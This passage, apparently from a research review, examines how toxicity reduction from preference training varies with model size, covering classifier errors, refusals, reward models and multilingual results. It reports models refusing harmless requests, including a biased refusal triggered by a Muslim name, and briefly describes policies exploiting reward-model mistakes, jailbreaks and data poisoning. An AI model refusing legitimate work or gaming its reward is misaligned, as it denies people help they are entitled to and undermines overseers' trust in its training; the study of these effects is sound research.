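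Hartmann and colleagues did not test the accuracy of these tools, but they report evidence that Perspective API performs poorly outside the task it was designed for. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human labels for incivility never exceeded 0.33. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a tool catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect tool scores 1. Part of the disagreement may arise because incivility and toxicity are defined differently.

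Researchers sometimes measure the toxicity of prompts with one tool and the toxicity of outputs with another. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* used prompt labels from Perspective API but scored the continuations with a classifier from the ToxiGen project. Its toxicity probabilities therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues, even though both studies used RealToxicityPrompts and 25 samples per prompt.

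Using the same tool for training and evaluation is also risky. Wang and colleagues used Perspective API both to choose text for domain-adaptive training and to score the resulting models. A model trained this way can learn to avoid whatever the tool flags, including harmless text, while still producing abuse that the tool misses.

### How classifier errors affect the reduction

If a classifier detects a share s of toxic outputs and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, the measured toxicity rate is

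measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s and f are the same before and after training, then

measured reduction = (s − f) × true reduction

With s at 80% and f at 4%, the measured reduction is 76% of the true one at every model size. Constant error rates therefore make the absolute reduction look smaller but don't create a trend with size.

False alarms distort ratios more. If training lowers one model's true toxicity rate from 20% to 2%, and another's from 20% to 0.1%, the true ratios are 10 and 200. With this classifier, the measured final rates would be 5.5% and 4.1%, and the ratios would be only 3.5 and 4.7, which hides most of the difference between the models.

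Classifier errors that change with model size can produce a false trend even in the absolute reduction. For example, if larger trained models express hostility more subtly, the classifier will miss more of it, and the measured reduction will be too large.

Requiring two classifiers to agree can reduce false alarms, but it can also let more harmful outputs go undetected. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) counted a model as having accepted a harmful request only when two classifiers agreed that it had. For example, if two classifiers made independent errors, and each wrongly flagged 4% of clean outputs and caught 80% of harmful ones, both would flag only 0.16% of the clean outputs and 64% of the harmful ones.

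### How a classifier can score a refusal

During a test, a chat model might receive an insulting sentence about Muslims to complete and reply that it won't continue a sentence that insults Muslims.

A toxicity classifier probably gives the refusal a low score because its tone is polite, and the study then counts it as a clean continuation. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much abuse users see, but it doesn't show that the model can write about Muslims without being abusive.

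The classifier might flag a refusal as toxic, especially if the refusal quotes the insult in the prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that merely mentioning a minority group can be enough. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A model that explains what is wrong with a prompt can therefore score worse than one that refuses vaguely.

A refusal replaces the continuation that the test was supposed to measure, whatever score it receives. This also happens in tests with fixed answers. *Orca 2* (2023) reports that the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat models sometimes refused to answer questions from a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on some questions gave an open-ended response instead of choosing one of the available answers.

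Refusal rates can differ between model sizes even on harmless prompts. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* tested models on completing 1,792 non-toxic sentences, three times each. The sentences were based on stereotypes in ToxiGen and used names that suggested a person's ethnicity or gender. Two people labelled each output, and a third settled disagreements. The Llama 2-Chat models refused 22% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 20% at 13 billion and 44% at 70 billion.

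These totals include refusals that were themselves harmful, which made up 3%, 3% and 9% of outputs. For example, when asked what activity Mohammed had signed his children up for, the largest model refused to promote "harmful or violent behavior", but it suggested an art class when the name was John.

The table uses these refusal rates to show how a classifier could create a trend. The calculation is based on the assumption that, at every model size, 5% of the outputs that aren't refusals are toxic.

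| Parameters | Refusals | Toxicity rate if no refusals are flagged | Toxicity rate if 10% of refusals are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 22% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 20% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 70 billion | 44% | 2.8% | 7.2% |

Excluding refusals, the largest model's continuations are just as toxic as the other models'. When refusals are included, it appears the least toxic if the classifier never flags them and the most toxic if the classifier flags a tenth of them.

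Leaving out refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. Models tend to refuse the prompts most likely to produce abuse, so a model that refuses often is scored on easier prompts. Comparing models only on the prompts they all answered gives them the same test, but it removes many of the hardest cases.

### Chat templates and short answers

A chat template marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant, so an unfinished sentence becomes a request that the model can decline. In the test with names, Llama 1 received only the unfinished sentence, while Llama 2-Chat received a blank to fill in and a system prompt. Llama 1 never refused, and 6% of its outputs were harmful. The prompt format could explain part of the difference between the models.

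Short answers can also make a model look less toxic because they contain fewer sentences that could be abusive. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, a ten-sentence answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one toxic sentence. If preference training changes answer length by different amounts at different model sizes, it can create a trend in measured toxicity without changing how abusive each sentence is.

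### False refusals

A false refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request because of a mistaken safety concern. Meta measured false refusals in six Llama 2 variants trained with different amounts of safety data. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% (one refusal) to 0.05% (eight refusals). On 210 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, rates ranged from 15% to 27% and increased with the amount of safety data. Llama 2-Chat refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a type of sweet, because it mistook the sweet for an illegal drug.

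Unlike these figures, the test with names compares model sizes. Refusals didn't increase steadily with size in that test, although the largest model clearly refused most often. Its higher refusal rate may come from Llama 2-Chat's training rather than from a general effect of size, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal varies more between model families than within them.

These rates also depend on how researchers identify refusals. Many studies look for phrases such as "I'm sorry". *FalseReject* (2025) warns that this misses subtle refusals. Matching phrases can also overcount refusals, since some models trained on Anthropic's data apologized for not understanding the question. *FalseReject* separates direct refusal, full compliance and safe partial compliance, in which the model avoids harmful content but still helps with the request. It counts safe partial compliance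 as a good result for both toxic and harmless prompts.

A model can refuse a request on one attempt and accept it on the next, so one response per prompt may not be enough. It can only give an estimated refusal rate of 0% or 100% for that prompt. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) generated 100 Llama 2 responses to each prompt and calculated the share that were refusals. If the true share is 50%, this estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

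### A protocol for comparing model sizes

1. Test the prompts on models outside the series first. Choose prompts that produce some toxic output after preference training but don't make nearly every base model output toxic.

2. Run each base and trained model with and without the chat template. Use the same system prompt, sampling settings and length limit at every size. Save every output.

3. Score all prompts and outputs together with one fixed version of an open classifier. Record the date, threshold and any instructions given to the judge. If new models join the comparison later, rescore a fixed set of texts first, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. If those scores have changed, rescore everything.

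4. Have people label a random sample of outputs from every size, before and after training, without telling them which model wrote each one. Include outputs that the classifier did not flag. Estimate s and f separately for each group, then calculate the corrected toxicity rate as (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

5. Label refusals separately from toxicity. A refusal detector needs its own check against human labels, such as those in WildGuardTest, a set of 1,725 examples described in *RSafe* (2025) that covers harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

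6. For each model, publish the number of toxic continuations, clean continuations, non-toxic refusals and toxic refusals, with all prompts in the denominator. Give the false refusal rate on a separate set of harmless prompts.

7. Calculate the reduction in percentage points, as a ratio and in log-odds, with uncertainty intervals that account for similar prompts. If a model has no toxic outputs, report the 3/n bound and don't rank it above a model whose interval overlaps with its own.

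## Why preference training might work better, or no better, in larger models

The standard mathematical account of preference training predicts that it lowers the log-odds of a toxic answer by the same amount no matter how often the model gave toxic answers before. If so, model size can affect this reduction only by changing how clearly the reward model separates toxic answers from clean ones, how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy, or how close training gets to its optimum.

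There is good evidence that larger reward models predict human preferences better. But when researchers enlarge the policy and keep the reward model fixed, the larger policy gains less from training.

### What the training objective predicts

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For a prompt x, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

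where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. With this definition of π*, the objective for any policy π can be rewritten as

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum, as it is for DPO.

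Now suppose that all toxic answers earn one reward and all clean answers earn a reward that is higher by D. Z(x) cancels out of the odds, which leaves

odds of toxicity after training = odds before × exp(−D/β)

The log-odds therefore fall by D/β, whatever the starting rate. With D/β = 3, two models with different starting rates would change as follows:

| Toxicity rate before → after | Absolute drop | Ratio | Log-odds shift |
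|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 1.2% | 18.8 points | 16.3 | 3.0 |
| 25% → 1.6% | 23.4 points | 15.3 | 3.0 |

The absolute drop is almost 5 points larger for the second model, though training is equally effective in both.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the shift in an average over many prompts can differ from D/β. For example, if a model's toxicity rate is 2% on half of the prompts and 38% on the other half, and training lowers the log-odds of toxic output by 3 on every prompt, the average rate falls from 20% to 1.5%, a log-odds shift of only 2.8. A large base model that imitates toxic prompts closely will have rates that vary more between prompts, so it could seem slightly less responsive to training for this reason alone.

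Log-odds shifts add up, so when preference training starts from an SFT model, the total shift from the base model is the shift from SFT plus the shift from preference training, D/β.

Best-of-n selection shifts the log-odds of toxic output more when the starting rate is lower. If a perfect judge picks the better of two independent answers, the output is toxic only when both are. A 20% rate falls to 4%, a log-odds shift of 1.79, and a 25% rate falls to 6.25%, a shift of 1.61. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on answers chosen in a similar way, so even a difference in log-odds shift between its sizes wouldn't necessarily mean that training worked better on one of them.

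### Toxic answers that the reward model misses

No reward model recognizes every toxic answer. Suppose that it gives a share m of them the same reward as a clean answer. Training then multiplies the odds of toxicity by

(1 − m) · exp(−D/β) + m

which can never fall below m. The table shows what this would do to a model that starts at 20%.

| Toxic answers missed | Toxicity rate after training, D/β = 3 | Toxicity rate after training, D/β = 10 |
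|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| none | 1.2% | 0.001% |

With moderate training, a reward model that misses 1% of toxic answers leaves a little less than half as much toxicity as one that misses 10%, and with much stronger training, about a tenth as much. A better reward model therefore matters most when training is strong, because most of the remaining toxicity then consists of answers that the reward model misses.

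This calculation assumes that the reward model scores the missed answers no higher than clean ones. If it scores some of them higher, training will make them more common.

### The KL penalty and how far the policy moves

The β that developers set is a poor guide to how much toxicity training will remove. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives Anthropic's value as 0.001. In those models, a reward gap of 1 means people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If toxic answers scored 1 lower than clean ones, D/β would be 1,000, and a policy at the optimum would never write a toxic answer that the reward model could recognize. Anthropic's models still wrote some harmful answers, so training must have stopped short of the optimum, or the reward model missed some of those answers, or both.

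Anthropic considered the penalty so weak that it might be unnecessary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested penalties of different strengths and found that a stronger one had much the same effect on real quality as stopping training earlier. Quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

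Meta set β half as high for its two larger Llama 2-Chat models as for the two smaller ones, which would double the log-odds shift at the optimum. But *Llama 2* describes PPO runs of only 200 to 400 iterations and says tests on held-out prompts were used to decide when to stop, so the actual effect may have been much smaller.

Removing toxic answers requires only a small change in the model's output distribution. If the trained model gives no toxic answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, its KL divergence from the starting model is −ln(1 − p), where p is the starting toxicity rate. The divergence is 0.22 for a starting rate of 20% and 0.29 for 25%. Choosing the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19, and choosing the best of 16 gives 1.8, by the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n selection, ln n − (n − 1)/n. In Anthropic's RLHF runs, the divergence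 was typically below 100, which leaves room for far larger changes.

A tight limit on how much training can change the model is therefore unlikely to explain the toxic answers that remain afterward. More likely, the reward model fails to detect them, or training mostly changes other things, such as helpfulness and style.

### Larger reward models

Anthropic trained reward models at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When it used only the helpfulness comparisons, their accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred roughly followed

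accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(M / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and M is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, and if it is base 10, by 2.5 points. In either case, doubling the number of comparisons helps as much as making the model about 4.4 times larger.

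The gain may be greater when a single reward model judges both helpfulness and harmlessness. These goals conflict so strongly that Anthropic's models trained on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models handled a mixture of the two kinds better. When Anthropic increased the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Anthropic suggests that large models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. If so, a large reward model could penalize abuse firmly without penalizing ordinary help.

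Meta likewise found that larger reward models were more accurate when trained on the same amount of data. But a small reward model may already be good enough at recognizing obvious abuse. The table shows how often Meta's two final reward models picked the answer that annotators judged safer, grouped by how much safer the annotators thought it was.

| Annotators' judgement of the preferred answer | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
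|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |

Even Meta's helpfulness reward model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, was right about 90% of the time when the difference between two responses was large. A choice between a string of slurs and a polite reply would usually fall in this group, so a larger reward model may add little there, though it could help more with subtle hostility. Meta doesn't break these figures down by reward model size, so they can't confirm this.

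#### The effect on the policy

A more accurate reward model matters only if it leads to a better policy. To test this cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

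The gold score first rose and then fell, as the policy began to exploit the small reward model's mistakes. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

gold reward = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). As the reward model grew, a stayed about the same and b shrank, so the policy could move further before its real quality declined, and it reached a higher peak.

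With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but training on four times as much new data did. This threshold is for comparisons of general quality, but a similar one may apply to toxicity. If only a few hundred pairs in a dataset contrast abusive text with clean text, a large reward model may not learn much more from them than a small one.

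The size of the reward model also seems to affect the policy. In one set of runs, Anthropic trained all seven policy sizes against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy had a reward model of its own size, as in the later red teaming study. The small policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly with a 52-billion-parameter judge. The trend in harmlessness scores in the red teaming study could therefore be partly due to its reward models. However, the judge may share some mistakes with the larger reward model, which would favour the policies trained against that model.

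#### The amount and type of preference data

More recent work puts more weight on the comparisons than on the reward model's size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once the policy has enough room to move, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise performance by about 41%. Size doesn't appear in the formula, although it could change the constant in front.

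The type of comparison can matter more than the number of comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. More data from the same source sometimes made reward models worse on RewardBench, a general test of their accuracy.

### Larger policies with the same reward model

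Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of different sizes with the same reward model and training method. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. They saw a similar decline with a larger reward model and called the pattern inverse scaling.

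This is evidence against a general rule that larger policies gain more from RLHF, but it is weak evidence about toxicity. The tests have right answers, and larger policies already get more of them right before RLHF. A smaller gain in percentage points can therefore be a larger gain in log-odds. For example, a rise from 50% to 54.4% is a log-odds shift of 0.18, while a rise from 90% to 91.9% is a shift of 0.23. Hou and colleagues show the gains but not the starting scores for each policy size, so the gains can't be converted to log-odds.

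Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 9 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter reward model gave better results than a 9-billion-parameter one on reasoning, but worse results on AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well answers suit users. They suspect that the larger reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences. Toxicity training depends on similar judgements, so the larger model's advantage on reasoning may not carry over to it.

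Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but it didn't exploit the reward model more. Both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the gold score and the small reward model's score was nearly the same. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's larger RLHF models scored well only because they were better at finding their reward models' mistakes, though a comparison of only two policy sizes is limited evidence.

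Their suggested explanation fits the formula for the optimum, in which the policy's size affects only the starting probabilities, π₀. The reward model and β determine how much each probability changes. A larger policy then starts from a better point but benefits no more from training than a smaller one.

#### How quickly larger models learn

With limited training, a larger model could still end up nearer to the optimum than a small one, or further from it, and there is evidence for both. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 6-billion-parameter policy had changed less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. If that also happens in toxicity training, a fixed number of steps would remove less toxicity from a larger model, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained models on non-toxic text.

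Anthropic expected larger models to respond well to preference training because earlier research had found that they learn more from each example and forget less of what they already know. The same ability can also make them less safe. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that larger models also learn harmful behaviour faster from bad training data.

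Anthropic's own runs showed no clear difference between sizes, since reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence at about the same rate for every policy. For small changes, the formula for the optimum gives

gain in reward ≈ √(2 · V · KL)

where V is the variance of the reward among the starting policy's answers. The similar rates therefore suggest that the answers varied in quality by about the same amount at every size.

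If reward depended only on toxicity, V would be D² · p(1 − p), which becomes very small when toxic answers are rare. RLHF has few chances to penalize toxicity when a policy writes only one toxic answer in a hundred. Differences in starting toxicity could therefore affect how much a model learns in a limited number of steps, even though they don't affect the log-odds shift at the optimum.

Small models may also learn cruder rules from the same preferences. In experiments with DPO and similar methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. A small model trained to be less toxic might similarly lower its toxicity score by writing short or apologetic answers, without learning much about what makes text abusive.

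### Instructions to avoid harm

A larger model might also better understand what counts as harmful. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether RLHF models produce less harmful output when told to avoid it. Across three experiments, this ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with both model size and further RLHF. They suggest that models of this size can follow instructions and have learned complex ideas such as stereotyping and discrimination.

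This is evidence that toxicity falls more in larger models when the prompt asks for less toxic output. It doesn't show that RLHF lowers toxicity more by default. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, but not without that instruction. Avoiding a stereotype is also harder than avoiding an insult, so the model size needed for the first may not be needed for the second.

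Later work disputes the threshold and the explanation. The title of *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) contradicts the idea that a model needs 22 billion parameters for moral self-correction. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) examined models' behaviour and internal activity and concluded that they are not morally sensitive and can't effectively use outside feedback when correcting themselves.

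In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that repeatedly instructing a model to improve its answer activates moral concepts in the model and makes it less uncertain, until further rounds have little effect. Under their explanation, which doesn't require much moral judgement, a small model could also benefit if it had learned the relevant concepts and could follow the instruction.

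### Toxic text in the pretraining data

A model's ability to recognize abuse also depends on its pretraining text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write it but worse at identifying it. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so heavy filtering could leave a reward model less able to tell toxic answers from nontoxic ones. That would make D smaller in the formula.

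*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by training 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on different proportions of clean and toxic data. A higher proportion of toxic data made the base model more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to remove, because the model represented toxicity more separately from other concepts.

The researchers removed toxicity with methods such as inference-time intervention, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. On both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, the models trained on toxic data had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than those trained without it.

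This gives some support to Meta's claim that less filtered pretraining data makes safety training easier. But the method here changes a model's internal activity as it writes, which is different from preference training. Because it targets a single internal direction, it should benefit especially when toxicity has its own distinct direction.

Li, Chen and colleagues studied only one model size. A larger model has more internal dimensions for keeping concepts apart, so it might separate toxicity more cleanly, even with fewer toxic examples in its training data. This could plausibly make preference training work better in larger models, but testing it would require repeating their experiment at several sizes.

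### What changes inside the model

Gehman and colleagues questioned whether training can ever really remove toxicity from a model. In their 2020 experiments, further training on selected text made GPT-2's unprompted output less toxic, but prompts could still bring out toxic continuations.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. Each layer contains thousands of fixed vectors that make certain words more likely, and the current text determines how strongly each vector contributes. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the model's internal activity, then found 128 vectors that pointed in a direction similar to the classifier's. Several promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting a toxic vector during generation reduced the mean toxicity score on especially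 difficult prompts from 0.453 to as little as 0.245.

The DPO training set contained 24,576 examples, each pairing an ordinary continuation with one deliberately steered towards toxicity. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. DPO lowered its toxicity score to 0.208 and only slightly reduced its ability to predict text.

DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. It made many tiny changes across the layers, which moved the model's internal activity away from the patterns that activate those vectors. The model kept its ability to write toxic text, and Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating the vectors. This may help explain why ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly reversed much of the toxicity reduction in some models.

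The experiment also shows how much suitable data can achieve in a small model. Every pair contrasted toxic text with ordinary text. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used data in which few of the pairs made this contrast, and their larger Pythia models showed almost no net reduction in toxicity. The prompts and starting points differ, but the results suggest that the relevance of the training pairs can matter more than model size.

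#### Harmful responses in larger aligned models

More extensive safety training may do more than build a bypass. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by pruning parameters, which means setting them to zero. They pruned the parameters they estimated contributed most to a jailbroken model's harmful answers, but spared those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Pruning only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks.

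The same parameters help produce different kinds of harmful output. For example, pruning the parameters identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech. The pruned models could still recognize and explain harmful content, but they refused harmless requests more often.

In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, researchers could remove harmful responses with less damage to other abilities after alignment training than before it. In OLMo 3 7B after SFT, this separation of harmful responses from other abilities depended mainly on the model's tendency to refuse, and it collapsed when the researchers disabled refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, they could reduce harmful responses even with refusals disabled. This suggests that preference training changes how the model produces harmful content as well as how often it refuses.

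Orgad and colleagues also report that the separation becomes stronger in larger models. This bears more directly on size than the other evidence on internal mechanisms. If harmful and ordinary abilities overlap less in a large model, training might suppress the harmful ones with less damage to the ordinary ones. That would fit Anthropic's finding that RLHF harmed the general abilities of small models but not large ones.

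However, the experiment measures how easily researchers can remove harmful responses by pruning, not how much preference training has already reduced them. Most of the harmful requests are also for something other than abusive language. Fine-tuning the pruned models on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge remains after pruning, as it does after DPO in GPT-2.

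## Languages other than English

Preference training is mostly in English, so a model could learn to avoid abuse in English and still produce it in Hindi or Czech. Most tests find that English preference training also lowers toxicity in other languages, though often by less. The little evidence on how this reduction changes with model size is mixed. Llama 2-Chat's reduction in Italian was larger at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. In a 2026 experiment on harmful requests, a 70-billion-parameter model ended up safer than an 8-billion-parameter one when the preference data covered every language tested, but less safe in several smaller European languages when the data was only in English.

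### Natural prompts in 17 languages

*PolygloToxicityPrompts*, by Jain, Kumar and colleagues, is the largest comparison. It contains 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. The researchers searched more than 100 million web documents, took equal numbers from four levels of Perspective API score, and used the first half of each document as a prompt. The prompts average about 400 tokens, far longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts.

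The researchers tested 62 models on samples of 5,000 prompts per language, testing each model only in languages that suited it. Perspective API scored ten continuations per prompt. Base models had an average score of 0.281. Instruction-tuned and preference-trained models scored 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations lower, respectively. These groups contain different models tested in different languages, so the averages are weak evidence of what preference training adds to SFT.

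Pythia's score on English prompts rose with model size, from 0.210 to 0.328, but across all the base models, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015.

The study also groups languages by how much data is available for them. The table gives mean toxicity scores for the multilingual models. Bloomz and Aya 101 are open instruction-tuned models.

| Model | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
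|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz, 560 million | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 |
| Bloomz, 1.1 billion | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 |
| Bloomz, 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| Bloomz, 7.1 billion | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |

Every model was most toxic in the low-resource group, but the three larger Bloomz models were least toxic in the medium-resource group, so toxicity does not rise steadily as data becomes scarcer. For GPT-3.5, the differences between groups are small, and its toxicity probability was highest in the medium-resource group. The low-resource group is also narrow, since the results table places 11 of the 17 languages in the other two groups. These include Hindi, one of the two languages with the most toxic output.

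From 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters, Bloomz's score rose by 0.024 in low-resource languages and by 0.006 or less in the others, so size may matter more where data is scarce. The 560-million-parameter model scored lower still, but its continuations averaged only 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect they were also of poor quality. The results don't include Bloomz's base versions, so they can't show a reduction.

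### Does the reduction widen?

The researchers could not conclude whether size affects toxicity in safety-trained models. They did not calculate the reduction in toxicity from the base model, but their full results include the data needed to do so for Llama 2 at two sizes. The first group in the table averages German, English, Spanish and French.

| Trained model | Prompts | 7 billion, base → trained | 13 billion, base → trained | Reduction at 7 billion | Reduction at 13 billion |
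|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | four languages | 0.271 → 0.093 | 0.298 → 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| Llama 2-Chat | Italian | 0.256 → 0.101 | 0.286 → 0.085 | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO | four languages | 0.271 → 0.096 | 0.298 → 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.190 |
| Tülu 2 with DPO | Italian | 0.256 → 0.122 | 0.286 → 0.120 | 0.134 | 0.166 |

The reduction is larger at 13 billion parameters in every row. For Llama 2-Chat, it is also larger as a ratio. If we treat the mean score as a rate, the log-odds shift for Llama 2-Chat grew from 1.29 to 1.64 in the four-language group and from 1.12 to 1.46 in Italian. The shift for Tülu 2 grew from 0.91 to 1.08 in Italian but stayed at 1.25 in the four-language group.

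The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the result for Llama 2-Chat. The widening of 0.046 in Italian has a standard error of about 0.004, calculated from the standard deviations in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. However, the result covers only two sizes, and Meta trained one chat model at each. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 2-Chat's scores rose again, to 0.086 and 0.096. The study has no base model of that size, but if one were no more toxic than the 13-billion-parameter base model, the reduction would shrink by about 0.01 in both language groups.

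In the four-language group, DPO reduced Tülu 2's toxicity probability from 12.0% to 9.5% at 7 billion parameters and from 24.4% to 14.3% at 13 billion. The larger model therefore improved more, the opposite of the result on ToxiGen. However, the mean score at 7 billion parameters rose slightly after DPO, from 0.087 to 0.096.

Training reduced toxicity less in Italian than in the four-language group at both sizes. The difference was larger for Mistral 7B, whose Instruct version scored 0.089 lower than the base model in the four-language group but only 0.040 lower in Italian. Zephyr-Beta, which was trained from the same base model, scored 0.053 lower than that model in the four-language group but 0.014 higher in Italian. Its toxicity probability in Italian still fell from 41% to 35%, so training made its worst outputs less toxic even though the average rose.

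Swallow, a family of Japanese models, has results at more sizes in one language. Its instruction-tuned models scored 0.159 at 7 billion parameters, 0.153 at 13 billion and 0.145 at 70 billion. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.311. Without scores for the larger base models, we can't tell whether the reduction grew with size, but the instruction-tuned models' scores differ little.

### The choice of preference method

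*PolygloToxicityPrompts* also compares preference methods, using English prompts and models trained on the same data, and finds no considerable difference in toxicity. Three versions of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) scored between 0.299 and 0.301. Twelve versions of Llama 1 (7 and 13 billion parameters), trained with DPO, PPO or a related method called KTO, scored between 0.266 and 0.292.

All these scores are close to or above the base-model average of 0.281, so the training may have barely reduced toxicity in any of the models. If so, the comparison can't show whether the methods differ when the data does teach a model to avoid abuse. The researchers suggest that preference data may matter more than the method.

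Two versions of Gemma 7B were trained on preference data entirely in English. The version trained on AI judgements was less toxic in English, but the one trained on human judgements was less toxic in other languages. Comparing two models' toxicity in English therefore does not reliably show which will be less toxic in other languages. The two versions came from different developers and were trained with different recipes, so the source of the judgements may not be the cause of the difference.

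### English-only DPO

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested transfer more directly by training six models with DPO on the same English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations that Lee and colleagues had used for GPT-2. They then tested the models in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt and scoring their toxicity with Perspective API.

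The prompts came from RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages. De Wynter and colleagues (2024) created it by having people adapt about 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts rather than translate them word for word. Some of the prompts in RTP-LX target abuse specific to one culture.

| Model | Toxicity probability, before → after | Absolute drop | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 42.9 points | 3.1 |
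| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 39.3 points | 2.5 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 34.7 points | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 34.1 points | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 44.1 points | 2.0 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 33.6 points | 1.5 |

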